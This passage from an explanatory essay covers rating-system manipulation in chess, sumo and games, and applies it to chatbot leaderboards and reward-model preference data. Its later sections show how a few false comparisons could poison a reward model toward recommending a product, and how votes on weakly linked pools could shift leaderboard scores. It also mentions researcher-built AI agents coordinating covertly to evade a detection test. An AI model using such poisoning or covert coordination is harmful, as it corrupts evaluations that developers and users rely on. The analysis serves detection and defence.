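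Elo-MMR still moves ratings faster for erratic players. If a player's past performances are widely scattered, most of their pulls on μ are already near their limit and hardly resist a change, so a new result shifts the rating further. But the deliberate losses stay in the sum of pulls and always leave the player with a lower rating than better results in the same contests would have.

This protection did not reduce accuracy. On Codeforces data, Elo-MMR correctly predicted which of two competitors would place higher 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.5% for Topcoder's formula. On Topcoder's own contests, the figures were 73.1% and 72.3%.

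The guarantee assumes that the contests each player enters stay the same, so it does not stop a player from skipping contests on bad days. It also assumes that everyone else's results and past ratings stay the same.

Lichess uses its own variant of Glicko-2, and *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2*, an unofficial post on the site, explains the differences. Lichess rates each game separately instead of grouping games into rating periods. This prevents the easy version of volatility farming, in which a player alternates between periods of wins and periods of losses. Lichess's code also caps volatility.

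Other changes concern players who stop playing after a winning streak to preserve a high rating, whom the author calls "peaksitters". Lichess lowered the minimum RD, so the ratings of active players swing less. Lowering it from 60 to 45, for example, would cut the gain from beating an equal opponent from about 10 points to 6. The site also increases the RD of inactive players and allows only players with a low RD on its leaderboards, so peaksitters soon drop off. This also removes much of the benefit of volatility farming, since farmers need to stop at a peak too.

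The author would nevertheless prefer the original Glicko-2 with proper rating periods, because a manipulator's rating would quickly return to its normal level and do less damage to opponents. Ebtekar and Liu's work suggests that this remedy has a drawback, since the farmer exploits the same quick return.

### Choosing an opponent

A player can also influence a rating by choosing whom to play, without losing on purpose. Some sites show a list of open challenges with each challenger's rating, and others let players abort a game without penalty after seeing the opponent's rating. Bodwin and Zhang studied whether a rating system can make this choice irrelevant.

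Suppose that a player's current rating is x, their true rating is x*, and their opponent is correctly rated y. The expected gain from one game is

K × [P(x* beats y) − P(x beats y)].

The first probability is the average result, and the second is the system's prediction. In Elo, the difference between them is greatest when the opponent's rating y is exactly halfway between the player's rating x and true strength x*. With K = 32, a player rated 1600 whose true strength is 1800 gains an average of 9.0 points per game against an opponent rated 1700, 8.3 against one rated 1600 or 1800, and 1.9 against one rated 1200.

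Underrated players gain the most points against opponents rated halfway between their own rating and their true strength, but overrated players lose the most against such opponents. Someone rated 1800 with a true strength of 1600 loses 9.0 points on average against an opponent rated 1700 but only 1.9 against one rated 1200. A player whose form varies can therefore keep a higher average rating by seeking halfway opponents on good days and opponents with much higher or lower ratings on bad days. Bodwin and Zhang cite experts' estimates that chess strength varies by about 200 points from day to day, but found no statistical study confirming them.

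They call a rating system "opponent indifferent" if a player's expected gain against a correctly rated opponent depends only on the player's own current and true ratings. They then prove that no such system can represent a game with an unlimited range of skill, meaning an endless ladder of players in which each beats the one below with at least some fixed probability above one half.

The proof shows that indifference forces K to be constant and winning margins to be additive. If each player on the ladder beats the next one down 75% of the time, each rung adds 25 percentage points to an even chance. The top player therefore beats the player two rungs below 50 + 25 + 25 = 100% of the time, and the ladder can't have a fourth player. In general, if each player beats the next with probability p, the ladder can have at most 2p/(2p − 1) players. Chess has far longer ladders. Bodwin and Zhang give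 the example of a master who beats an expert 95% of the time, an expert who beats a hobbyist just as often, and a hobbyist who in turn beats a beginner.

Their workable alternative requires indifference only between reasonably even opponents, meaning those against whom the player's chance of winning is within a chosen distance P of one half under both the player's current and true ratings. A system proposed by the chess statistician Jeff Sonas in 2002 meets this requirement. In his system, the chance of winning rises in a straight line with the rating difference up to 400 points, then stays flat. On the straight part, the expected gain is K × a × (x* − x), where a is the slope of the line, so it doesn't depend on the opponent's rating.

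Whether this is a good trade depends on how well a straight line fits real games. Sonas found that the line did as well as Elo's curve among strong players, but in 2011 he found that Elo's curve seemed better across all FIDE-rated games. The alternative also does nothing about players who choose when to play. Someone who stays away on bad days gains more than someone who picks distant opponents, because the player who stays away loses nothing.

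### Votes between chatbots

The documented cases of volatility farming come from games, and the proofs concern players who want higher ratings. The formulas are the only basis for judging whether similar tricks would work on votes between AI answers.

Volatility farming works only if ratings change in steps whose size depends on earlier results. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all votes at once has no such steps. It is also monotonic for a fixed set of comparisons, meaning that changing one vote from a loss to a win for chatbot A raises A's score more than any other chatbot's. If another chatbot's score rose the most, its predicted number of wins would go up but its actual number would not, and the fit requires the two to be equal. Votes against one's own chatbot can therefore only lower its score relative to the others.

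A reward model learns in steps from small batches of comparisons, but developers usually shuffle the data first, so an annotator cannot arrange for bad answers to come early and good ones late.

A leaderboard that used Glicko-2 would in principle be open to volatility farming, but a dishonest voter would have little use for it. Players farm volatility because they can always lose but cannot always win. A voter can report either result at will, and would normally do better by voting for the favoured chatbot every time. Voting against it first would help only if the larger rating gains afterwards more than made up for the votes used on losses.

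Systems that adjust each annotator's weight are a closer parallel. A standard rule for combining yes-or-no judgments weights each person by the logarithm of the odds that they are right. Someone who is right 90% of the time counts 5.4 times as much as someone who is right 60% of the time. If an annotator judged honestly until their weight was high and then lied, their false answers would at first carry that high weight. Unlike a volatility farmer, this annotator has to judge accurately first to gain the extra weight.

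Attackers can also exploit adaptive sampling, in which a site collects more votes on pairs whose order is still uncertain. Suppose honest visitors prefer chatbot A to chatbot B 60% of the time. After 100 votes, A's lead of 60 to 40 is about two standard errors from a tie, so the site might turn to other pairs. If an attacker adds 20 votes for B, the pair looks tied and the site keeps showing it. The attacker then gets more chances to vote on it, and other pairs get fewer votes.

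But showing the uncertain pair more often also brings in more honest votes. To hold the tie, the attacker has to add 20 false votes for every 100 new honest ones, or one vote in six. High volatility enlarges only the cheat's own rating changes, whereas adaptive sampling also collects more evidence against the attacker. Adaptive sampling therefore helps the attacker only if they can reach the uncertain pair more easily than ordinary visitors.

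Adaptive sampling also weakens the guarantee that losses are never rewarded, because a vote can now change which comparisons the site collects next. Ebtekar and Liu ran into a similar problem when they tried to speed up Elo-MMR by comparing each player only with opponents of similar rating. They warn that the guarantee no longer holds exactly if the system picks different opponents for each player.

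If votes followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, the choice of opponents would affect how precise a chatbot's score is but would not shift it in a predictable direction. Tang and colleagues found that real votes depart from the model, so some opponents may be easier for a chatbot to beat than their scores suggest. A few early losses could then match the chatbot with those opponents more often and leave it with a higher score.

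## Win trading and closed pools

Win trading means arranging results between players so that one or both gain rating or rank. Unlike volatility farming, in which players lose games themselves to set up later gains, win trading relies on a partner to lose. The partner may be a friend, a paid stranger or a second account that the winner also controls. Some partners want a win in return later, an arrangement that some sumo wrestlers have made.

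When both players have the same K-factor under Elo, the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser loses. Partners who arrange wins can therefore raise one rating only by lowering another. If they take turns winning, both end up roughly where they started, so taking turns helps them both only where wins earn something besides rating, such as prizes.

### Two accounts

Suppose two accounts start at 1500, K is 32 and the same account wins every game. The first win is worth 16 points. The winner is then the favourite, so the second win is worth 14.5 points and the tenth 7.5. The winner has gained about 110 points after 10 games, 310 after 100 and 510 after 1,000, and the partner has lost the same number.

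The gains shrink because each game widens the gap by twice the points that change hands. Once the gap is large, every further 400 points cut the value of a win to about a tenth. The 101st win brings 0.9 points and the 1,001st less than 0.1. Opening the next 400 points of gap therefore takes about ten times as many games, and only half of those points go to the winner. After k games, the gain is close to

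200 × log₁₀(0.37 k).

Shah (2024) proves in *Achieving the Highest Possible Elo Rating* that, under the standard formula, two accounts cannot do much better than having one beat the other every time. The gain grows logarithmically with the number of games, and at K = 32 no mixture of wins and losses can beat a plain run of wins by more than 80 points.

Arranged wins yield more points when the loser is at a rating floor, because the loser's rating can't drop and the gap between the two players' ratings widens only half as fast. The February 1996 minutes of US Chess, then known as the USCF, describe players abusing this by arranging matches and private round robins, in which everyone plays everyone, to take points from opponents at their floors.

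The federation's board voted 7–0 that nobody could gain points from a player at the rating floor in such events. The rule also denied points to honest winners. The board shelved it three months later, according to the USCF's May 1996 minutes, and *USCF Policy Board and Board of Delegates Meetings* (Lieberman, 1996) reports that the federation's delegates rescinded it in August.

Under a rule that treats any rating gap above 400 points as 400, the winner's gains stop shrinking once the gap reaches 400. At K = 32, every win is therefore worth at least 2.9 points. The winner gains the first 200 points in about 30 games, then about 2.9 points with each further win.

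| Arranged wins at K = 32 | Gain with two accounts | Gain if the partner stays at a floor of 1500 | Gain if gaps above 400 count as 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 130 | 110 |
| 100 | 310 | 490 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 510 | 900 | 3,020 |

FIDE has such a rule for players below 2650. There is a reasonable case for it, because strong favourites do worse in practice than Elo's formula predicts. A FIDE analysis found that favourites had fallen well short of their expected scores since January 2022, so under the full formula they would lose too many rating points by playing weaker opponents.

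The rule also fixes the number of wins a player must buy to reach a given rating. At the minimum gain of 1.6 points per win, a player rated 2000 with K = 20 reaches 2400 after 250 arranged wins. K then falls to 10, and the player needs another 313 wins at 0.8 points each to reach 2650. Beyond that, FIDE counts the full rating gap. A win over someone rated 1500 then earns nothing, because FIDE's conversion table gives the favourite an expected score of 1 for any gap above 735 points.

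### Chains of accounts

A cheat with more accounts can keep the rating gaps small without relying on the rules. In *Becoming the World's Highest Rated Chess Player*, Shah (2022) arranges the accounts in a line and chooses a gap, A. Before each game, the cheat starts at the top of the line and finds the first account that is rated less than A points above the next one. That account then beats the next one. Points move up the line from neighbour to neighbour, so no account has to beat one rated far below it.

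If five accounts start at 1500, with K = 32 and A = 400, they finish at about 2300, 1900, 1500, 1100 and 700. To reach these ratings, the second account must pass 800 points to the first, the third 1,200 to the second, the fourth 1,200 to the third, and the fifth 800 to the fourth. These transfers total 4,000 points. Each game moves at least 2.9 points, because no game starts with a gap above 400, so the scheme takes at most about 1,400 games. Two accounts would need about 27,000 games to give the top account the same 800-point gain.

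Nine accounts can lift the top one by 1,600 points in at most about 8,400 games. Two accounts would need more than 270 million.

The height of the chain grows in proportion to the number of accounts, n, but the number of points that have to move grows like n³. There are n − 1 links, and the points that cross a typical link grow like n². For a long chain, doubling the gain therefore takes about eight times as many games. In Shah's notation, the highest rating that n accounts can reach in k games grows like

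min(n, k^(1/3)),

apart from logarithmic factors. Shah also proves an upper limit for the standard formula. However many accounts the cheat has, the rating cannot grow faster than k^(1/3) × (log k)^(1/3), so accounts beyond roughly the cube root of the number of games add little.

The result depends on the formula for the expected score. If a win earns no points beyond a certain rating gap, two accounts soon stop climbing, but a chain still climbs at the cube-root rate. If the points for a win never fall towards zero, two accounts can rise in proportion to the number of games. The 400-point rule has this effect, so a cheat who can use it doesn't need a chain.

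Shah assumes that K is fixed, that ratings can fall without limit and that they change after every game. If a federation instead rated 30 arranged wins together, using the players' starting ratings, the winner would gain 480 points rather than 200, unless another rule limited the gain for the period.

The proofs also assume that the accounts play only arranged games. If the owner of the account rated 2300 really plays at 1500 strength, the account loses about 16 points on average in each honest game against an opponent rated 2300. To keep the rating, the owner has to stop playing or avoid outsiders.

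### Claude Bloodgood's prison pool

A closed pool is a group of players who play almost only each other. Their results determine the differences between their ratings, but they play too few games against outsiders to show how the group's overall level compares with everyone else's.

Claude Bloodgood became the second-highest-rated chess player in the United States by playing in such a pool while serving a life sentence for murder in Virginia. He had been the rating statistician of the state's chess federation in the late 1950s, according to Wall (2020) in *Claude Bloodgood (1937-2001)*, and understood the system well. From 1993 to 1999 he played 3,174 rated games in prison and won over 91% of them.

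Wall gives Bloodgood's rating as 2702 in 1996 and 2712 in January 1997, behind only the grandmaster Gata Kamsky. Other accounts give Bloodgood a peak of 2789 in June 1996, but that figure is uncertain because Wall lists 2789 as Kamsky's rating in January 1997.

Wall writes that whenever a new prisoner arrived, Bloodgood arranged for the other rated prisoners to lose to the newcomer, then beat the newcomer himself to gain rating points. Games between established players mostly move existing points around. A new player has no points to lose and gets a first rating calculated from early results, so each arrival could add points to the pool.

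In *Killer Bloodgood*, a post on the US Chess forum, Grinberg counts 699 prison tournaments in about five years, or one every two to three days. Some were open to outsiders, and the outsiders Grinberg knew thought Bloodgood played more like a 1700 than a 2700. Several other inmates also had master ratings. These tournaments do not explain the whole rise, because Bloodgood's listed rating had already jumped from 1873 in 1978 to 2386 in 1993. Grinberg found no recorded games between those dates.

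Bloodgood maintained that he had done nothing wrong and blamed the way the federation ran its ratings. By some accounts, he warned the federation about closed pools while his rating was climbing. The publisher's synopsis of his chess opening book, *The Tactical Grob*, listed at Blackwell's, partly supports him. The synopsis writer, who had once accused Bloodgood of manipulation, argues that such a crude scheme would not have worked with so many players.

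Bloodgood's winning percentage alone cannot justify his rating of 2712. A player who wins 91% of the time should be rated about 400 points above the average opponent, so his opponents would have needed an average rating of about 2300. That is above the American master level of 2200, yet many of the inmates had learned the game from him. The ratings of the whole pool were almost certainly far too high.

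But a pool's ratings can become inflated even if nobody throws a game. A common formula for rating newcomers scores each game as the opponent's rating plus 400 for a win or minus 400 for a loss, then averages the scores. Under this formula, a beginner who honestly loses to someone rated 2650 gets 2250 for that game. The federation's formula seems to have had a similar flaw, because Lieberman reports a decision in August 1996 that new players should no longer be able to gain points by losing. The visitors' opinion of Bloodgood's play is good evidence that his rating was wrong, but it does not show whether he rigged the games.

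According to Grinberg, the federation investigated once it realised that his rating might qualify him for the US Championship. At the August meeting, delegates barred prison members' ratings from "Top 50" lists and from use in invitations. The new board also allowed the executive director to revise any player's rating on the advice of the ratings committee.

In the USCF's August 1996 agenda, that committee also proposed that when a prison member became a regular member, the federation would treat the old rating as if it rested on a single game, so that results against outsiders would quickly replace it. In a later revision, the USCF Ratings Committee withheld bonus points from players who met the same opponent more than once in an event, which is hard to avoid in a small pool.

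The ban on using prison ratings for invitations did not correct the ratings. Bloodgood was still rated 2639 when he died in 2001.

### Chatbots with few links to the rest

A win trader needs a partner who gives up points, and cannot take points from a strong opponent who refuses to cooperate. A dishonest voter on a chatbot leaderboard has no rating to lose and needs no one's consent to record a win for a favourite over the strongest chatbot on the site.

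However, the attacker cannot keep out honest votes on the same chatbots, as a win trader can keep out honest games. Suppose a chatbot is exactly as good as its opponents and 10% of the votes on it are false votes in its favour. It then wins 55% of its comparisons, and its score settles about 35 Elo points too high. The attacker cannot raise the score further without increasing the share of false votes.

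A batch Bradley-Terry fit also makes dummy partners useless. If chatbot A beats a new entry, B, a thousand times and B has no other results, the fit can account for all those wins by lowering B's score, so A's position relative to the other chatbots does not change. In Elo, the same wins would raise A's rating because B enters with a standard rating and can lose points to A. Some batch methods pull every score towards an average, and under these A would still gain slightly.

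Closed pools remain a problem in a batch fit. If nobody has compared a chatbot in one group with a chatbot in another, an operator could add 500 points to every score in the first group and the model would fit the votes equally well. If visitors have made a few comparisons between the groups, those few votes determine how far apart the two groups' scores are.

Suppose two groups of equally strong chatbots have thousands of votes within each group but only ten between them, split five to five. An attacker adds ten votes between the groups, all for the first group. The record becomes 15 to 5, and every chatbot in the first group rises by 191 points relative to the second, including chatbots the attacker never voted on. If the attacker instead cast all ten votes for one of two chatbots that had split 1,000 votes evenly, the gap between them would move by about 3 points.

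An operator can notice such a weak link because an offset based on ten evenly split votes has a standard error of about 110 points. But the attacker's votes reduce the standard error to about 90, which makes the estimate look more precise. Honest votes on more pairs across the two groups would correct the offset.

Large leaderboards, with thousands of comparisons per chatbot, are probably well connected overall, but a new chatbot's rating or a separate ranking for a rare language could still depend on a handful of votes.

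### Answers compared only once

In reward-model data, most answers appear in only one comparison, so almost every pair of answers is a closed pool of two. If developers fitted a separate score for each answer, as rating systems do for each chess player, they could not rank answers from different pairs. A reward model links pairs through whatever text the network treats as similar.

Annotators normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so answers to different prompts have no direct links. This does little harm, because the chatbot needs to learn which of its possible answers to a given prompt is better, and the level of the scores for another prompt doesn't affect that choice.

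Having few comparisons between different kinds of answers to the same prompt matters more. Suppose a simple reward model adds up weights for features of the text, and one feature is whether the answer recommends a certain product. If both answers in a comparison recommend it, the weight cancels out of the difference between their scores, so the comparison provides no information about the weight. If a dataset contained 1,000 comparisons that mention the product but only ten in which just one answer recommends it, those ten would determine the weight.

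If the ten comparisons are evenly split and the answers are otherwise equal, the weight is zero. Adding ten false comparisons that favour the product raises the weight to the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The model then gives an answer that recommends the product a 75% chance of beating an equally good answer that does not. The arithmetic is the same as for the two groups of chatbots.

In a real network, the features overlap more than this. Honest comparisons about advertising in general, for instance, would probably affect how the network scores a recommendation for one product, so ten false comparisons would often have less effect than in this example. The overlap could also spread the false preference to other products.

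Weak links are harder to find in preference data than in chess. A chess official can list who has played whom and spot a group that never plays outsiders. Two answers from different comparisons are linked only to the extent that the network treats them as similar, and that can change during training.

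## Detecting collusion from results

A game that one player has agreed to lose can look like any other game, so an investigator who has only the results must look at many games together and compare them with what honest players would have produced. The accuracy of this comparison depends on the assumptions about how honest players behave.

### The eighth win in sumo

The best-known study of this kind, *Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002), examines professional sumo in Japan. A wrestler in the top ranks fights 15 bouts in a tournament, and eight or more wins guarantee a rise in the rankings. Duggan and Levitt calculated that an ordinary win raises a wrestler about three places and the eighth win about eleven. Each place is worth roughly $3,000 a year. A wrestler with seven wins and seven losses on the last day can therefore gain about $33,000 by winning, while an opponent who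 already has eight wins gives up only about $9,000 by losing. Both are better off if the first wrestler pays the second any amount between those sums to lose.

Duggan and Levitt examined almost every top-rank bout from January 1989 to January 2000. They counted each bout once for each wrestler, for a total of over 64,000 wrestler-matches. If all wrestlers were equally strong, 19.6% would finish a tournament with seven wins and 19.6% with eight, as in 15 tosses of a coin. The actual figures were 12.2% and 26.0%.

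Because wrestlers differ in strength, Duggan and Levitt also compared these bouts with others between the same two wrestlers. When only one of them needed to win the last bout to reach eight wins, that wrestler won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. This excess was about 15 points for wrestlers still within reach of eight wins on day 14, 11 points on day 13 and 5 on day 12. There was no clear excess on day 11.

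These figures give a rough estimate of how common rigging was. If half of the last-day bouts were rigged and the other half split evenly, the wrestler who needed the win would get it 75% of the time, which is 25 points above an even chance. The estimate assumes that rigging explains the whole surplus, but a wrestler who needs a win also has reason to fight harder.

### Rigging or extra effort

The best evidence that effort is not the whole explanation comes from later meetings of the same two wrestlers. A wrestler who had won a bout while short of eight wins was about 8 percentage points less likely than normal to win the next meeting with the same opponent. By the meeting after that, results were back to normal. Wrestlers who had lost such a bout showed no new drop at the next meeting. This pattern would be expected if the winner repaid a favour, whereas extra effort in one tournament gives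 no reason to do badly in the next. Sumo results also do not generally alternate between the same opponents.

Duggan and Levitt estimate that wrestlers gave back about two thirds of their surplus wins the next time they met the same opponents. They consider this too little in return for throwing a bout, so wrestlers probably also paid in cash, which cannot be detected from match results.

The surplus also disappeared in three tournaments held while the press was reporting allegations of rigging. Scrutiny gives a wrestler who needs an eighth win more reason not to cheat, but it doesn't reduce his reason to fight hard. This evidence is weaker because it comes from only three tournaments, and the difference was statistically significant in only two of the three versions of the analysis.

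Another test uses the stables in which wrestlers live and train. When wrestlers from one stable did unusually well in crucial bouts against another, the other stable's wrestlers also did well when they needed the win. For every 10 percentage points of extra success in other crucial bouts between two stables, a wrestler's chance of winning the current one rose by about 3 percentage points. Effort would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because a stable whose wrestlers fought harder would win its own crucial bouts but also resist more in its opponents' crucial bouts.

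Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 colleagues as corrupt and 14 as honest. When two of the supposedly corrupt wrestlers met, the one who needed the win had a surplus of 26 points. Crucial bouts involving a supposedly honest wrestler showed no significant surplus. The results match the accusations impressively well, although the two former wrestlers may have based some of their accusations on the same results.

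Other tests were less conclusive. The surplus vanished when the opponent was competing for a tournament prize, but such an opponent would also try harder in an honest bout. The number of meetings in the previous year had no significant effect, although the theory of repeated games predicts more collusion between wrestlers who meet often, because they have more chances to repay or punish each other.

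### What the 2011 scandal confirmed

In February 2011, Japanese police investigating illegal betting on baseball found text messages in which sumo wrestlers arranged the results of bouts. The sumo association cancelled its next tournament and sanctioned 23 people, and it described the rigging as an entirely new problem.

Hori and Iwamoto (2013) tested that description in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, using nearly 390,000 bouts from November 1988 to July 2012, including bouts between trainees. The table shows their results for salaried wrestlers below the highest ranks, whom they expected to trade wins most often.

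| Period | Surplus on the last day, in points | Standard error | Change at the next meeting after winning a crucial bout, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1989 to January 2000 | 27 | 2 | −14.5 |
| March 2000 to January 2011 | 11 | 2.5 | −3.0 |
| May 2011 to July 2012 | 7 | 7 | −3.1 |

The messages confirmed that wrestlers rigged bouts, and the earlier results contradict the association's claim that the practice was new. The surplus had fallen by more than half before the scandal. Hori and Iwamoto mention an earlier replication that attributes the decline to a temporarily weaker reward for the eighth win, but they find this explanation unconvincing and leave the cause open.

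Hori and Iwamoto conclude that after the scandal rigging fell too low for statistics to detect. However, the last row of the table covers only eight tournaments, and with a standard error of 7 points, the surplus could still have been as large as in the previous decade. They also acknowledge that wrestlers may have become better at hiding the rigging.

The results for trainees are further evidence against the effort explanation. A trainee fights seven bouts in a tournament, and the fourth win matters as the eighth does for senior wrestlers. Yet trainees who needed that win showed no surplus of wins, either before or after 2000. They have less money to buy wins, and they seldom meet the same opponent in the next tournament, so they have little chance to return a favour. Their prizes are also smaller, though, which may reduce effort as well as rigging.

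Hori and Iwamoto could check the statistics against a list of people the association had punished. In crucial bouts from 2000 to early 2011, the surplus was 4.5 points when neither wrestler was later sanctioned, 12 when one was and about 20 when both were. So on average, the association had punished the wrestlers who were most involved. But the 4.5-point surplus was also statistically significant, which suggests that the association had missed others.

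### Soviet draws

Chess players can collude without either of them losing the game. In a tournament where everyone plays everyone, two strong players who agree to a quick draw get half a point each and save their energy for other opponents. If their ratings are equal, the draw does not change either rating.

The American grandmaster Bobby Fischer accused Soviet players of doing this after the 1962 Candidates tournament in Curaçao, which decided who would play for the world title. According to *Did the Soviets Collude Against Bobby Fischer?*, an investigation on Lichess, Fischer also accused them of advising each other during games and accused one of deliberately losing to the others.

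Moul and Nye (2009), in *Did the Soviets collude?*, tested the accusation on games from 1940 to 1978. They used international qualifying tournaments, in which Soviet players faced foreign rivals, and Soviet national championships, in which there were no foreigners to save energy for. The results fit an agreement among the Soviet players to draw, but did not fit honest competition among them. In simulations of the period's five main Candidates tournaments, Soviet players won all five 60% of the time with collusion and 25% without it.

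The sweep alone is weak evidence of collusion, because it was only 2.4 times as likely with collusion as without. Someone who initially put the probability of collusion at 50% would raise it to 71%. The case therefore depends more on the pattern of draws. The simulations are also sensitive to the details of the model, since an earlier draft put the probability of a sweep under collusion at 75%.

A chess historian's blog post, *Calculating Collusion* (2010), argues that the ratings in that draft were unreliable because Soviet and Western players rarely met and so formed two nearly closed pools. The ratings made the American Samuel Reshevsky the favourite for the 1953 Candidates tournament, 16 points above Vasily Smyslov. Yet Smyslov had won four of their postwar games, drawn nine and lost none. If the ratings underestimated Soviet players as a group, the chance of an honest sweep was above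 25%.

Estimates of Reshevsky's chances in 1953 depend on the same ratings. Moul and Nye estimated that he had a 27% chance of winning a fair tournament and an 8% chance of winning against colluding opponents.

The 1952 qualifying tournament at Saltsjöbaden provides evidence that does not depend on ratings. The five Soviet players drew all ten games between them, nine within 22 moves. If such players normally drew 60% of their games, all ten would be drawn by chance in about one tournament in 165. However, two players who are content with half a point can agree to a draw at the board without any earlier arrangement. The results suggest that these players were not trying to beat each other, but do not show whether anyone had organised the draws.

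### Networks in team games

In an online game with millions of players, investigators often have no particular pair or threshold to examine. In *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games* (2022), Greige, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues searched for opponents who behaved like teammates. In the game they studied, 20 teams land on a map and fight until one is left. Some teams had secretly agreed to spare each other and attack the rest.

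The researchers described each pair of opponents by how close together they landed, how close together they finished, how many matches they shared, how many of those were consecutive, and whether they had also played on the same team. The game randomly matches players of similar skill, so two players who keep meeting may have arranged to join at the same time. The researchers also plotted these links as a network and found tightly connected groups.

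They then used an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly divides the data at random values of randomly chosen measures. An unusual pair is separated from the rest after only a few divisions, so it is scored as more suspicious. The method doesn't need confirmed examples of cheating, which was important because the game's designers had identified fewer than 100 colluders.

In the larger dataset, with 173,603 players over three days, the designers judged 14 of the 20 most suspicious pairs probable colluders. In a second dataset, they confirmed 16 of the top 20. But the designers relied mainly on repeated consecutive matches and close finishes, which the algorithm also used, so their agreement with it is not fully independent evidence. The researchers didn't measure how many colluders the algorithm missed. It also flagged some pairs for finishing unusually far apart, the opposite of what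 colluders do.

A larger player base also produces more false positives. Greige and colleagues calculate that two random teams have a 0.094% chance of finishing next to each other in the top ten in three matches out of five. Among 100,000 pairs that had each met five times, about 94 would do so by chance. Strong teams regularly finish near the top, so the real number of innocent pairs would probably be higher. The researchers therefore recommend that a person review every flagged pair before any ban.

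### From a pattern to a person

Even strong evidence that a group contains cheats is weak evidence against any one member. If half of the crucial last-day sumo bouts were rigged, then in every 100 such bouts the wrestlers who needed to win would get 50 wins from rigged bouts and about 25 from honest ones, so the probability that a given win was rigged would be two thirds. Sōkokurai, one of the wrestlers whom the association dismissed after the 2011 scandal, challenged the decision in court, won in March 2013 and returned to competition that July.

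Accusations based on a rare streak often commit the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if someone is innocent with the probability that they are innocent given the evidence. *Kramnik vs Nakamura* (Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov, 2024) works through a chess example. In November 2023, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik questioned a run in which Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast online chess, scored 45.5 points in 46 games.

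Nakamura's rating was about 366 points above the average of his opponents, which gave him an 89% chance of winning each game. The probability of exactly 45 wins in 46 games was therefore 2.9%. Turning this into a probability of guilt also requires knowing how common cheating is. Maharaj and colleagues used an estimate of one cheat in 10,000 from another former world champion, Viswanathan Anand, and assumed that a cheat would certainly produce such a run.

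Among 10,001 players in the same position, one would then be a cheat who had the run, and about 286 would be honest players who also had it. The probability that a player with this record had cheated would be 1 in 287, or 0.35%. If one player in about 500 cheated, the probability would be 6.5%. Anand's figure is a personal estimate, so the exact answer is uncertain, but the rare result doesn't make guilt likely in either case.

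Nakamura objected that Kramnik had picked the run out of more than 3,500 games. Maharaj and colleagues reject this by citing the likelihood principle, under which it does not matter why someone stopped collecting data. But selecting the most striking part of the data differs from deciding when to stop collecting it. More than 3,500 games contain 76 separate blocks of 46. If Nakamura had played them all against similarly weaker opponents, the chance that at least one block was this good would be about 90%. Li Haoyu's losing streak raises the same problem.

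Ordinary play can also look like coordination. In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Slany and Kienreich describe an example from contests in 2004 and 2005 between computer programs that repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. The two researchers openly entered groups of programs that recognised each other by their opening moves. The helpers then hurt all the other programs but let their leader exploit them. The researchers entered another group under an invented person's name, and the organisers apparently did not notice.

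Slany and Kienreich's entry narrowly lost to a program called APavlov in a league that allowed only individual programs. Two of the lowest-scoring programs seemed to be giving APavlov points, but they behaved the same way towards Slany and Kienreich's entry, which had no helpers. Both leading programs had tried to repair a breakdown in cooperation, and their attempts happened to make the weak programs cooperate even while being betrayed. Slany and Kienreich conclude that collusion is "essentially undetectable" when such simple moves can trigger it.

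Colluders who know the test can also adapt to it. Kashaev, Plávala and Aguiar (2024), in *Entangled vs. Separable Choice*, explain that the sumo test looks for one wrestler's behaviour changing with the other's stakes. They show that two people can coordinate without failing such a test. Suppose each person has either low or high stakes and chooses one of two actions. Let E be how often their actions match minus how often they differ. If both follow plans made in advance and cannot communicate afterwards, then

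E(low, low) + E(low, high) + E(high, low) − E(high, high) ≤ 2.

To see why, we can write each planned action as +1 or −1, with a for one person and b for the other. The left side becomes a_low × (b_low + b_high) + a_high × (b_low − b_high). One bracket is always zero and the other is 2 or −2, so neither the total nor its average over many plans can exceed 2.

Colluders who always match in the first three situations and always differ in the fourth reach a total of 4. Each can still choose each action half the time, whatever the other's stakes, so testing one person's behaviour at a time does not detect the collusion. In sumo, this scheme would work only if the rules allowed draws and uncounted forfeits. Kashaev and colleagues also built a pair of AI agents that used the scheme, which the researchers designed and the agents did not discover themselves.

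A failed test does not prove cheating either. Kashaev and colleagues examined 53 final-round group matches at European football championships, in some of which a draw was enough for one or both teams to qualify. They rejected the hypothesis that the teams acted separately (p = 0.015). But draws were equally common when a draw suited both teams and when it suited neither (4 of 13 matches in each case). The researchers say the teams may just have adapted to the same tournament standings, or the model of effort may be wrong.

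Researchers can rarely find out how often such methods are right. *Integrity at Stake* (2026), which uses unusual betting volumes to look for fixed football matches, names the shortage of verified cases as a major difficulty. Sumo is an exception because the police found messages in which wrestlers arranged to fix bouts.

### Applying the tests to votes and annotations

None of these studies tested people who compare AI answers. The nearest evidence on crowd workers comes from reports on the trade in annotator accounts, none of which describes workers who agreed on false answers. Whether the sumo methods would catch colluding voters or annotators depends on four premises.

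| Premise | Sumo | Leaderboard votes | Paid annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a known threshold, a win is worth more | The eighth win | Sometimes, such as when a chatbot is close to first place | Sometimes for pay, but not for poisoning |
| The same pair meets repeatedly | Yes | Chatbots do, but voters do not meet | Only if two annotators judge many of the same comparisons |
| Repayment shows in later results | Partly | No | No |
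| Identities are stable | Yes | For chatbots, but often not for voters | For accounts, but not always for the people using them |

The threshold test applies best to leaderboards, where an operator could check whether a chatbot wins more often when a few extra votes would put it in first place. Extra effort would not explain such an increase, because an unchanged chatbot does not answer better when its rank is at stake. However, publicity about a close race could attract visitors who honestly prefer the chatbot's answers. Someone poisoning a reward model has no threshold to reach and can spread false comparisons evenly over time.

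The best evidence in the sumo study was visible repayment, which is missing from preference data. Voters and annotators have no rank to lose, so they need no favour in return, and if someone pays them in cash, their later comparisons need not change.

An operator can make up for some of this with better records. Each comparison needs an annotator ID, a time, the two answers and the order in which they appeared. Times can reveal accounts that always vote in the same short bursts, or that one person seems to use in turn. IDs let the operator check whether the same annotators keep favouring the same chatbot or kind of answer. Neither check would work on an anonymous site that issued a new ID for every visit.

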